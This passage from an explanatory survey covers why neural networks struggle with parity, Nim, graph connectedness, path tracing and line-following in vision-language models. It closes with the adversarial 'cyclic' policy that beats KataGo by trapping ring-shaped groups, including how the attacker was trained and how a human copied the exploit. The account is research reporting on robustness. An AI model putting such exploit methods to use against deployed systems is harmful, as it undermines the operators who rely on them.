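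The parity of all d bits is a single known function, so a learning program could output it without any training data. The arguments about an unknown subset therefore do not apply to it, but the pictures with 169 squares show that networks can fail on it too. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) gave an explanation for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They proved that with Gaussian starting weights and Gaussian noise at each step, training makes no meaningful progress on any particular parity unless the number of steps, or some other quantity such as the width, is exponential in the number of bits the parity covers.

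Their explanation rests on what a hidden unit computes before training. A unit with random weights is active when a weighted vote of the bits is positive. Shoshani and Shamir show that the squared correlation between such a vote and the parity of a set S averages less than 6·e^(−|S|/4). If all the weights have the same size, the correlation with the full parity is much larger and falls only as 1/√|S|, but Gaussian weights almost never come close to being equal in size.

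Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues proved in *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) that a network can learn the full parity efficiently when its starting weights are exactly +1 or −1. Adding enough Gaussian noise to those weights prevents learning. The architecture, training data and target are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the starting weights.

### Long flat stretches and sudden success

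Networks also learn parity from ordinary starting weights when the label depends on only a few of the bits. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on strings of n = 10, 20 or 30 random bits, labeled by the parity of k = 2, 3 or 4 of them. They generated fresh strings at every step and tried fifteen network configurations with batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, with at least one of four learning rates, 5 or more of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. Transformers were less reliable and needed batches of at least 16.

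The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, and that power was higher for larger n. This agrees with the failures at 30 bits. A random subset of 30 bits contains about 15 of them, and there are 155 million subsets of that size, compared with 4,060 subsets of 3 bits. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks need on the order of n^(k−1) steps when k is at least 2. Researchers have proved it only under special assumptions.

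In nearly all the configurations, the error stayed near 50 percent for most of the run and then fell quickly to zero. Barak and colleagues proved that for an idealised network that multiplies k weighted sums, with k at least 3, the share of training time spent above 49 percent error approaches 1 as n grows.

The network does not seem to be searching at random for the right subset, although a random search would produce a similar curve. A random search sometimes succeeds early, but Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs. Widening the network should also speed up a random search proportionally, but beyond a certain width it brought no further gain. The largest change in any weight since the start of training also grew steadily throughout the flat stretch, so a network can be progressing towards the solution while its error and accuracy barely change.

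The progress comes from a small difference between the gradients of relevant and irrelevant bits. The gradient for the weight on bit xᵢ averages the label times xᵢ times the unit's activity (1 if active, 0 if not). With bits written as +1 and −1, the label is the product of the k relevant bits, so multiplying it by xᵢ gives a product of k − 1 bits if xᵢ is relevant, because xᵢ cancels, and k + 1 bits if it isn't. A unit that starts with equal weights on all bits is active when most bits are +1, and this majority correlates more strongly with products of fewer bits. The relevant weights therefore get a slightly larger push at every step. Barak and colleagues show that the gap is about n^(−(k−1)/2), so roughly n^(k−1) examples are enough to detect it. For 30 bits, that is on the order of 900 examples for k = 3 and 27,000 for k = 4. They proved this for equal starting weights and found gaps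 of similar size in experiments with other starting weights.

Elimination is faster than this only if the labels are clean. Researchers believe that if even a small fraction of the labels are wrong, every method needs a number of steps that grows as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. The security of some cryptographic schemes depends on this assumption. Gradient descent may therefore be about as good as any available method for learning sparse parities from noisy labels.

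### Parity inside a game

Perfect play in the game of Nim requires computing parity. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find out who is winning, a player writes the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and puts a 1 below each column that has an odd number of ones and a 0 below each of the others. The resulting number is the nim-sum, and the player to move loses against perfect play exactly when it is zero.

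| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the twos column is odd here, so the player to move can win by taking two counters from the heap of 3. This leaves 1, 4 and 5, with every column even. Any move by the opponent changes a single heap, so it makes at least one column odd. The first player can always make all the columns even again.

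Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, tested whether a program in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, can learn this by playing against itself. In AlphaZero, a policy network proposes moves, a value network predicts the winner, and a search uses both to look ahead. The policy network is trained to imitate the search, and the value network is trained on the results of the games. Zhou and Riis used an LSTM, a network that reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a memory, so it could in principle track parity as it reads. They wrote each remaining counter as a 1 and each removed counter as a 0.

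The smallest game starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the larger ones add a heap of 11 and then one of 13. In the seven-heap game, the last binary digit of the nim-sum is the parity of all 49 symbols that stand for counters. A partial view of the board can be useless for judging who will win. In the five-heap game, exactly one of the ten possible sizes of the last heap makes the position a loss for the player to move, whatever the first four heaps hold.

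The policy network clearly beat random choice on five heaps but was nearly indistinguishable from it on seven. Playing strength, which Zhou and Riis measured against earlier versions of the same program, rose quickly on five heaps, slowly on six, and hardly at all on seven after about 420 rounds of training. They also checked how often the value network named the correct winner:

| Heaps | Positions in the game | Search simulations per move | Accuracy of value network | Accuracy of always answering "won" |
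|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% | 94% |

The last column is calculated from the nim-sum and does not appear in Zhou and Riis's paper. The player to move can win from most Nim positions, so a program that always answered "won" would be as accurate as the value network on five heaps. It would be more accurate on six and seven heaps if the 10,000 random positions that Zhou and Riis used there were an even sample of the game. The network's 90 percent accuracy on five heaps is therefore no evidence that it learned any parity, and 50 percent is the wrong baseline for guessing. The policy results are more informative.

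The search corrected the policy network's errors in some positions but not in others. With six heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, the only winning move takes the whole heap of 10. The policy network gave its four highest probabilities to losing moves, but the search preferred the winning move after 65,536 simulations and gave it 99 percent of its visits after 4 million. With five heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move takes seven counters from the last heap, but the policy network gave a 97 percent probability to taking eight. The search still failed after 4 million simulations. Judging by the reported percentages, it visited the winning move once in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in 4 million. The search revisits moves it evaluates as good, so the value network probably misjudged the position after the winning move as well.

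At the start of the seven-heap game, the policy network spread its probability almost evenly over the moves, and the value network rated every outcome close to even. After more than 4 million simulations, each winning move had received only about 1 percent of the visits. Zhou and Riis list taking seven from the heap of 9 as one of these winning moves, but by the nim-sum the winning move from that heap takes three. Chess programs have the same problem on a smaller scale. In a pawn ending that imitates a two-heap version of this game, the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, gave 50 percent to a losing pawn move and 21 percent to the winning one, but the program's search corrected this after a few positions.

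A program can also win from the starting position without learning the rule. Zhou and Riis describe a game with one heap of 2 and a large number of heaps of 1. If there are 100 heaps of 1, the winning first move takes both counters from the heap of 2, and every later move can only remove a single heap. A program that memorises the first move therefore wins every game it starts. To play correctly from a position where some of the single counters are already gone, it must determine whether the number left is odd or even.

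To find out whether self-play or the networks caused the failures, Zhou and Riis replaced both networks with lookup tables on five heaps and kept everything else the same. The table of moves reached about 80 percent accuracy, roughly twice that of the policy network, so self-play and search did produce usable training targets. The other table was about as accurate as the value network at predicting the winner. Because a table stores a separate entry for every position, it cannot generalise to unseen ones and is useful only on small boards.

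In a second control, each player could take counters only from their own heaps, which removes parity from the game. The program learned to play well within ten rounds of training, which shows that the code and the input format work. But the best strategy in this version is to take one counter per turn, which is much simpler than almost any alternative to parity that a fairer comparison might use.

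Zhou and Riis tested only one kind of network, and they point out that it treats the order of the heaps as meaningful, although the order doesn't matter in Nim. They do not claim that AlphaZero-style programs can never master the game. Self-play makes learning harder because the value network learns from games between weak players, who often lose positions they should win. In earlier work, Zhou and Riis found that when a modest share of the labels is wrong, networks learning parity on moderately long strings do no better than guessing.

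## Paths and loops in networks that pass information between neighbours

Minsky and Papert's procedure for testing connectedness follows a boundary from one square to the next. A graph neural network also passes information between neighbours, but at every point at once. Its input is a graph, a set of points with lines joining some of them, such as the atoms of a molecule and their bonds. Each point has a state, which is a list of numbers. In each layer, the network computes a new state for every point from that point's old state and the states of its neighbours. This is one round of message passing.

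In the basic version that Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2019) give in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, the new state of a point v is

σ(W₁·f(v) + W₂·Σ f(w)),

where f(v) is the old state of v, the sum runs over its neighbours w, and σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂, which all points share. To answer a question about the whole graph, the network adds up the final states of all the points and computes its answer from the total. This last step is the readout.

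### How far information travels

After L rounds, a dot's state depends only on dots at most L steps away. If every dot in the drawings of one loop of 24 and two loops of 12 has its own name, and messages carry these names, then after five rounds a dot's state can contain the names of five dots in each direction. With the dot itself, these form an open chain of 11 in either drawing. In the sixth round, a dot on a loop of 12 receives the name of the opposite dot from both sides, which shows that the loop is closed. On the loop of 24, this happens only in round 12.

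In *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*, Alon and Yahav (2020) use the term under-reaching for the case where a network has too few layers for distant points to affect each other's states. This limits what the network can express, whatever its weights, and adding layers removes the limit. A powerful readout can also get around it. In *What graph neural networks cannot learn*, Loukas (2019) notes that after a single round each point's state can list its neighbours, and the readout can reconstruct the graph from these lists. The readout then has to solve the whole problem by itself.

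### One ring of six or two triangles

If the points have no names, more rounds do not help a network tell a ring of six points from two separate triangles. Every point starts in the same state, say 1, because nothing distinguishes one point from another. Suppose each point adds its neighbours' states to its own in every round. Every point in both graphs has two neighbours, so each round triples every state, from 1 to 3, then 9, then 27. After three rounds, the readout adds up six states of 27 and gets 162 for both graphs.

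The same thing happens under any other rule. As long as all states are equal, each point combines its own state with two identical copies, so the shared rule gives every point the same result and the states stay equal in every later round. The network must therefore give both graphs the same answer, although only the ring is connected and only the other graph contains triangles. Information from a point does return to it, after three rounds in a triangle and after six in the ring, but without names it is indistinguishable from information from anywhere else. This can cause errors in any network that adds up the liberties of a ring of Go stones by passing counts from stone to stone.

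This is a limit on what the network can represent, and *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) stresses that it comes from the architecture and holds at any depth. The network cannot tell apart two graphs with the same number of points if every point in both has the same number of neighbours, as in the drawings with 24 dots. Morris and colleagues give an example within a single graph, made of a triangle and a separate loop of four points. Every point receives the same state, so the network cannot identify the points of the triangle or count triangles.

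The problem does not arise in an open chain, because its ends have only one neighbour. Under the same rule, a chain of six points has the states 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 after one round and 5, 8, 9, 9, 8, 5 after two, as the difference spreads inward from the ends. Two chains of three each have the states 2, 3, 2 after one round, so their combined total is 14, compared with 16 for the chain of six. Any local irregularity can serve as a reference point in this way, but a closed loop of identical points has none.

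### The Weisfeiler-Leman test

In 1968, Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman published a test for whether two graphs have the same structure, which also shows which graphs message passing can tell apart. All points start with the same colour, unless the input already labels them. In each round, a point's new colour encodes its old colour and how many neighbours it has of each colour. If the two graphs ever contain different numbers of points of some colour, they have different structures. If the number of colours stops growing before that happens, the test has found no difference, though one may exist. The ring and the triangles keep a single colour in every round, so the test cannot distinguish them.

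Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, and Morris and colleagues both proved that if a message-passing network produces different outputs for two graphs, the test also separates them. This is because a colour records everything the network can use. If two points have the same colour after a round, they had the same colour before it and their neighbours' colours matched. So if equal colours implied equal states before the round, the network computes equal new states for both points.

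Some networks fall short of the test. Xu and colleagues show that a network matches it only if different collections of neighbour states give different results. A sum can achieve this, but an average cannot, since {1, 3} and {1, 1, 3, 3} both average 2. A maximum cannot either, because it ignores repetition. Xu and colleagues built a network that uses sums and matches the test. On standard graph datasets, it fitted the training data almost perfectly, while weaker variants often fitted them badly, as would be expected if their expressive power were limited.

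To distinguish graphs that the test cannot, a network has to work on something larger than single points. Morris and colleagues give each set of k points a state, which initially records the pattern of lines within the set. Of the 20 sets of three points in each graph, two have all three lines in the two triangles and none do in the ring, so the graphs differ before any message passing begins. Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Powerful Graph Networks*, keep a state for every pair of points and multiply the resulting tables as matrices. If table A has a 1 for each pair joined by a line and a 0 elsewhere, the diagonal of A³ counts the closed walks of three steps. Its entries add up to 12 for the two triangles and 0 for the ring. Working on larger sets takes more memory and computation, since a graph with 10,000 points has 100 million ordered pairs.

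The limit may rarely matter in ordinary use. *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need* (Zopf, 2022) found that the Weisfeiler-Leman test can identify almost all graphs in most standard datasets, and concluded that expressiveness does not limit message-passing networks in practice. But identifying a graph is less demanding than computing a property of it. A network that gives every training graph a different output can memorize the right answers without learning a rule for connectedness that works on new graphs.

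### Names help, but width still limits

Loukas proves that the identity limit disappears when every point has a unique name. The network can then compute anything a computer can compute about a connected graph, provided its layers are powerful enough, its states can be as large as necessary, and it has at least as many layers as there are steps between the two points farthest apart.

The next limit appears when states have a fixed size. If a state holds w numbers, one line carries about w numbers per round in each direction, so d rounds carry about d·w. Researchers in distributed computing had already proved how many rounds a network of computers needs for various problems when each message is small, and Loukas translated their results. For graphs of n points, he shows that:

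- detecting a loop of a given odd length, five or more, requires d·w to grow at least like n/log n;
- checking whether a marked part of a graph is connected requires d to grow at least like √(n/w)/log n;
- approximating the shortest route between two points within any constant factor has the same requirement as the marked part.

The last requirement holds even on some graphs whose points all lie within about log n steps of one another, so under-reaching does not explain it. These are limits on what the networks can express, but they apply only to the hardest graphs of each size and to networks without a readout. Ordinary graphs may be much easier.

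Loukas also trained 240 networks of varying depth and width to decide whether a graph of 8 to 44 points contains a loop of four points. Half the graphs in each set of 1,000 training and 200 test examples contained such a loop. When every point had a fixed name, even small networks correctly classified all test graphs of up to 16 points. On larger graphs, no network exceeded 95 percent accuracy, and on the largest the best stayed below 80 percent. Loukas warns that training may have missed better weights, so the drop could come from training as well as from too little width.

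He then changed only the information each point started with. When the points had no names, or carried only their number of neighbours, the networks could not detect the loops even in the training graphs, as the theory predicts. They solved the task when the names were fixed, but failed to generalise to new graphs when the names changed from graph to graph. Fixed names let a network learn facts about particular points, such as which lines tend to form a loop. When the names change, the network has to learn to use them only to check whether two messages came from the same point.

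### Too much information for one state

Alon and Yahav found another obstacle in graphs that branch. The number of points within reach can grow exponentially with the number of rounds, but the state summarising them stays the same size. They call this over-squashing, and they tested it on a binary tree in which information flows from the leaves to the root. Each leaf has a letter and a different number of blue neighbours, and the network must output the letter of the leaf that has as many blue neighbours as the root. The matching can happen only at the root, so the letters and numbers of all the leaves have to reach it.

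Alon and Yahav count the arrangements of letters that the root's state must distinguish. By their formula, a tree of depth 4, with 16 leaves, requires about 29 bits, which fit in one 32-bit number. Depth 7 requires about 590 bits and depth 8 about 1,430. A state of 32 such numbers holds 1,024 bits, so no choice of weights can make it large enough for depth 8.

Actual networks failed at much smaller depths. At depth 4, the common graph convolutional network classified only 70 percent of its training examples correctly, even after training on them tens of thousands of times. Two designs that can filter incoming messages, and so can ignore the half of the tree without the right leaf, still reached 100 percent. At depth 5 no design did. Widening the states to 512 numbers allowed the networks to fit trees up to depth 7, where 19 numbers would be enough to store the information. Alon and Yahav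 note that gradient descent may not find a way to store the information even if one exists, so the failures at small depths are probably failures of training. Generalisation plays no part, because the errors are on the training examples.

They also looked for the effect in real data, a collection of about 130,000 small molecules. They took networks that other researchers had carefully tuned and connected every pair of atoms in the last layer only. The average error in predicting chemical properties fell by 42 percent, while doubling the size of the states reduced it by only 5.5 percent. Under-reaching cannot explain the gain, since the original networks already had enough layers to span the whole molecule for at least 90 percent of the molecules.

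Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, trace over-squashing to lines with negative curvature, which are roughly bridges between two regions with few short detours around them. They propose adding and removing lines to widen these bottlenecks. However, *Position: Don't be Afraid of Over-Smoothing And Over-Squashing* (2026) questions how much over-squashing matters in practice, since its experiments show no consistent gain in accuracy from reducing it. The extra connections in Alon and Yahav's last layer may therefore have helped for some other reason, since they also change the network in other ways.

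A plain ring does not cause this kind of over-squashing, because each round brings only two more points into reach. For long loops, the main obstacles are the number of rounds needed and the lack of names for the points. Over-squashing matters more for connectedness in graphs that branch heavily, where a state has to summarise many routes before the network can tell which one leads to the right place.

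### Following a dashed line in a picture

The identity limit does not affect convolutional networks in the same way, because they can weight the neighbour on the left differently from the neighbour above and use the edges of the picture as landmarks. But they still have to carry information along a path one neighbourhood at a time. In *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units*, Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced the Pathfinder task to measure how well networks do this.

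Each Pathfinder picture has 150 by 150 pixels and contains two curved, dashed paths with the same number of dashes, along with several shorter paths as clutter. Two small circles mark the two ends of one path in half of the pictures, and one end of each path in the other half. The network has to determine whether a path connects the circles. Both kinds of picture look the same close to a circle, so the answer depends on where the path leads. Linsley and colleagues made three sets of a million pictures, with paths of 6, 9 and 14 dashes, and used 90 percent of each set for training.

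"Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units" compared feedforward networks, which process the picture once from the first layer to the last, with recurrent networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly to its own output. The paper's own recurrent layer, the hGRU, lets each unit exchange signals with units up to seven positions away in each direction, repeating this for up to eight steps.

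| Network | Longest paths it learned | Weights, compared with the hGRU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 convolutional layer | 6 dashes | 1 to 10 times |
| 3 layers | 9 dashes, except with the smallest windows | 1 to 10 times |
| 5 layers | nearly 14, only with the largest windows | 1 to 10 times |
| ResNet with 152 layers | 14 | almost 1,000 times |
| Fully convolutional network | 14 | 200 times |
| U-Net | 14 | over 350 times |
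| SegNet | 14 | 400 times |
| hGRU, 1 layer, 8 steps | 14 | 1 |

The networks with one layer were at chance on paths of 9 and 14 dashes. With windows at most 20 positions wide, they resemble Minsky and Papert's diameter-limited perceptrons and probably cannot express the property for long paths. Among the ResNets, convolutional networks that add each block's input to its output, the 18- and 50-layer versions failed where the 152-layer version succeeded, even though they shrink the picture repeatedly and so have receptive fields that cover all of it. Linsley and colleagues trained the ResNets for only four passes through the data, so the shallower versions may have failed because of their training. They may instead have had too few steps to follow a winding path, and the results do not show which explanation is right.

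The U-Net, the SegNet and the fully convolutional network were designed for segmentation, which means labelling each pixel with the region it belongs to. Their success shows that feedforward convolutional networks can both express and learn this task, though they needed many weights. The hGRU needed at least four steps for paths of 6 dashes, six steps for 9 and eight for 14. People also take longer to judge a connection as the distance along the curve grows. But the test pictures had the same path lengths as the training pictures, so none of these results show how a network would do on longer paths.

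Later benchmarks made the task harder by presenting the picture as a sequence. *Long Range Arena* (2020) reduces the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels and feeds them to transformers row by row, so two pixels that touch vertically are 32 places apart. It also cites Kim and colleagues on the trouble that clutter and variable path shapes cause convolutional networks. *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) describes an extended version of the task, Path-X, with pictures of 128 by 128 pixels and sequences of about 16,000 pixels.

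### Inside and outside

Deciding whether a point lies inside a closed curve is a related problem for segmentation networks, and there are two simple ways to solve it. The first marks the edge of the picture as outside and spreads the mark to neighbouring blank pixels until it meets the curve. This is message passing, and it takes as many rounds as there are steps in the longest route the mark must follow. In a picture 150 pixels wide, a spiral corridor one pixel wide between walls one pixel thick is about 11,000 steps long.

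The second method draws a straight line from the point to the edge of the picture and counts its crossings with the curve, ignoring places where it only touches. The point is inside exactly when the number is odd. This avoids the long route but requires computing parity. In the same picture, a row has at most about 75 crossings, and a layer with one threshold unit per crossing can compute their parity. A network whose receptive field spans the picture can therefore represent the distinction between inside and outside with a modest number of units.

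Training may not find either method. On rounded shapes, a network could do well by checking whether the outline is close by on all sides. This check fails for a point deep in a spiral corridor that opens to the outside, because the point lies outside the curve but has walls on almost every side. A test of insideness would therefore need curves that wind far more than those in the training pictures.

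### Vision-language models that jump to the next line

Vision-language models combine a vision encoder, which processes images, with a language model that answers questions about them. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well six of these models follow a line, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They adapted their first task, a circuit board with wires, from Shmuel Berman and Jia Deng (2025), removing all crossings and overlaps. The model had to name the coloured dots along a given wire in order. Gemini 3 Flash did this correctly for 76.7 percent of the wires, GPT-5.4 for 51.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 12.5 percent. Between 40 and 54 percent of each model's errors were jumps, in which it started on the right wire but switched to a neighbouring one.

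The second task isolates this error. Hong and colleagues drew a single spiral with eight coloured dots and wound it more and more tightly while keeping its length and thickness the same.

| | Loose spiral | Tight spiral |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 8.7% |

Path length cannot explain the drop, because both versions have the same number of steps along the line. Resolution doesn't seem to be the main cause either, since doubling it brought no substantial recovery. The models have a method that works when the turns are far apart but fails when another turn is close, so this is mainly a failure of generalisation. A rule such as "go to the nearest dot" would produce the same pattern, because on a loose spiral the nearest dot is usually the next one along the line.

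Hong and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read facts from the internal states of a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. A probe could always read a dot's colour from the part of the picture containing that dot. The colour of the next dot along the line was harder to read from there, and more so as other lines came near. At the best layer of the vision encoder, the probe's accuracy was 57.0 percent with no other line, 48.4 percent with one and 36.6 percent with two. The model's own tracing accuracy fell from 100 to 98 to 28 percent across the same conditions. Other shapes in place of the extra lines had little effect. A low probe score shows only that a simple classifier cannot read the information, so the vision encoder may still pass it on in a more complicated form.

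Larger vision encoders in two model families were hardly better at representing the next dot. Letting the models reason at length before answering gave most of them limited gains, but it raised GPT-5.4's score on the tight spiral by 55.5 percentage points. The needed information had therefore reached its language model in some form, and its low score without reasoning is not a fixed limit on what its weights can do. Its average reasoning grew from 501 tokens on the loose spiral, where it described the line from dot to dot, to 3,443 on the tight one, where it divided the picture into rings and worked out which dots belonged to each. Kimi K3 sorted dots by their distance from an estimated centre. This can give the right order on a spiral, but on an arbitrary curve the distance from the centre does not show which dots the line joins.

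Written instructions for tracing step by step did not substantially improve performance either. When Hong and colleagues asked the models to write such instructions themselves, the models mostly described the correct procedure but still failed to carry it out. Hong and colleagues found that the models also jumped to nearby lines on metro maps and in photographs of tangled cables. They caution that companies can change their closed models between versions, and that errors and written reasoning are only indirect evidence of how a model works.

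In *TraversalBench*, Petrova, Chen and Soljačić (2026) ask models to list, in order, the labelled corners of a single bent line. They vary how often the line crosses itself, how much it winds, how many corners it has and how many other lines run nearby. They found that nearby lines have a weaker but compounding effect. This is milder than the collapse on the tight spirals, where the competing line is part of the same curve and runs parallel to it throughout. In a separate test of reading order, they found a consistent left-to-right bias. On a line that runs that way, the bias would give the right answer without any tracing, so a benchmark needs paths in all directions to expose it.

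## Circular groups in Go and the liberty-counting explanation

A group of Go stones is a graph in which adjacent stones are neighbours, and a group that forms a large closed loop contains a ring. KataGo plays far better than any person, but it misjudges such groups so badly that a program weaker than most amateurs beats it in nearly every game. David Wu, who created KataGo, thinks its network adds up liberties by passing counts from stone to stone, which gives wrong totals on a ring.

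### The attack on KataGo

Like AlphaZero, KataGo combines a search with a neural network that proposes moves and estimates who will win. Each step of the search, called a visit, examines about one more position. More visits make KataGo stronger, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that 128 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

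Wang and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, but the opponent learned by playing against fixed copies of KataGo, first early, weak versions, then the strongest version, and finally that version with more and more search. The opponent could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but it had no access to the weights. Its training took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

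An earlier opponent had won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, then trained a new opponent the same way against the patched program. This opponent, the cyclic adversary, wins by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones. It used 600 visits per move in all the games below.

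| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins, KataGo with the patch | Adversary's wins, KataGo without it |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% of 1,048 games | 100% of 1,000 games |
| 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 games | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million | not tested | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million | not tested | 72% of 50 games |

Fifty games are too few to show that 10 million visits protect KataGo better than 1 million, but the drop from 97 percent is too large to be chance. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

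The adversary is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it in the games on the project's page *Human games*. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats every professional, by exploiting one specific error in KataGo's judgement.

### How the ring dies

A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits. Before move 10, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 percent, and a strong human player in its position would also have had a large advantage. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board that would normally be judged dead, and KataGo took control of the area around it. Black's stones there formed a closed loop around the dead-looking group. From move 74, the adversary used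 that group as the inner part of an encirclement, and it surrounded the loop over more than a hundred moves.

Before the adversary's move 189, Black could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. A person who had played for only a few months might have found that move, but KataGo played elsewhere. After move 189, nothing could save the ring.

In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances usually stays above 99 percent for most of the game and then drops sharply, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. Sometimes the estimate swings back and forth before settling. The adversary's estimates change much more slowly.

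Search can correct a bad estimate by playing out the moves that lead to the capture, but it relies on the network to evaluate the position at the end of each line. If those evaluations remain wrong until the stones come off the board, the search has to read all the way to the capture, which it is unlikely to do in a line that the network rates as safe. Wang and colleagues found that in 25 games KataGo lost at the lower search setting, its last chance to win came on average 6.4 moves before the capture. In 25 games where KataGo used 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. The adversary had probably learned to set deeper traps for opponents that searched more.

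Wang and colleagues also let KataGo search longer on ten positions where it had made the losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, even 1 billion visits led to a losing move every time. They conclude that search helps but that no practical amount of it will remove the weakness.

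The adversary trained on boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, but it only builds rings, and only wins, on boards of at least 12 by 12.

### A person can do it too

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and learned to win the same way without help from a computer. He first builds a group that KataGo is likely to surround. Once KataGo's stones encircle it, he surrounds them from outside and makes the capture certain before KataGo defends. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

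On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot run by someone else and the strongest bot on the server at the time. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, with each program using 100,000 visits per move.

Pelrine's wins show that the weakness does not depend on an exact arrangement of stones. A person can describe it in a sentence and use it in a new game, whereas an adversarial image often depends on a pattern of small pixel changes that no person could learn to produce by hand.

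### Wins against other programs, and errors in test positions

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 percent) against ELF OpenGo. Even the best human players almost never beat these programs, but win rates this low could suggest that the weakness is mostly specific to KataGo.

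However, the adversary wins only if the other program plays into a ring and then misjudges it. The adversary had learned which moves lead KataGo into the trap, and during these games it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, so its predictions were often wrong. The win rates are therefore weak evidence of how well Leela Zero and ELF judge rings.

An experimenter can test a network's judgement alone by placing a ring on the board and reading the network's output. Wu did this by hand with Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, an independent copy of AlphaZero for Go, and reported on the forum LessWrong in 2023 that all three misjudged rings as badly as KataGo did. The adversary won less often against Leela Zero and ELF than against KataGo. Wu thought a program's style of play might make rings easier or harder to set up, but that the difference was probably more because the adversary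 had trained only against KataGo. He gave no scores, so his tests show that these programs share the error but not how often each one makes it.

*Adversarial policies in Go* adds Sai, Golaxy and FineArt to the list of programs vulnerable to the attack. All of these programs use convolutional networks, but they were also all trained through self-play, so the cause cannot be identified from the list alone. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) reject convolution as the explanation after an experiment with a transformer, and regard self-play as the likelier cause, in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*

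### Passing counts along a group

Wu proposed his explanation in 2022, soon after the attack became known, in *Ars Technica article about go*, a Go forum thread where he posted as lightvector. He gave what he called an oversimplified version of the algorithm he thought a network tends to learn. The algorithm starts anywhere on the group, follows the stones in every direction, and adds up eyes and liberties until it reaches the end of each branch. If the total comes to two eyes or many liberties, it counts the group as safe.

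In 2023 comments, Wu explained how a convolutional network could count a group's liberties. A layer with 3 by 3 windows passes information only between adjacent points, so a count has to travel along the group one step per layer. Suppose a stone has received a count of 3 liberties from the east and 1 from the west, and has one liberty of its own to the north. It adds its own liberty to each count, passing 4 to the west and 2 to the east. Each layer has its own weights, so the network has to learn each step separately.

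Passing liberty counts from stone to stone gives the right total for a group that branches without forming a loop. Removing any link between two stones splits such a group into two parts, so the count arriving through that link covers only one part. In a ring, a count can travel around and return to the stones it came from.

Consider a row of 20 stones, each with one liberty that no other stone touches. In every round, each stone sends to the right 1 plus the last number it received from the left, and sends to the left 1 plus the last number it received from the right. It estimates the group's liberties as 1 plus the last numbers it received from both sides. The end stones receive nothing from one side, so the numbers stop growing. By round 19, every stone has the correct total of 20.

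If the same 20 stones form a ring, no stone is at an end. After t rounds, each stone has received a count of t from each side, so its estimate is 2t + 1.

| Rounds | Stone at the end of the row | Tenth stone in the row | Any stone in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| 19 | 20 | 20 | 39 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 81 |

The ring has 20 liberties throughout. Such a ring can occur on a real board as the border of a 6 by 6 square, which has 20 stones. Each stone has exactly one liberty if White holds the inside points next to the ring and one of the two outside points next to each corner stone.

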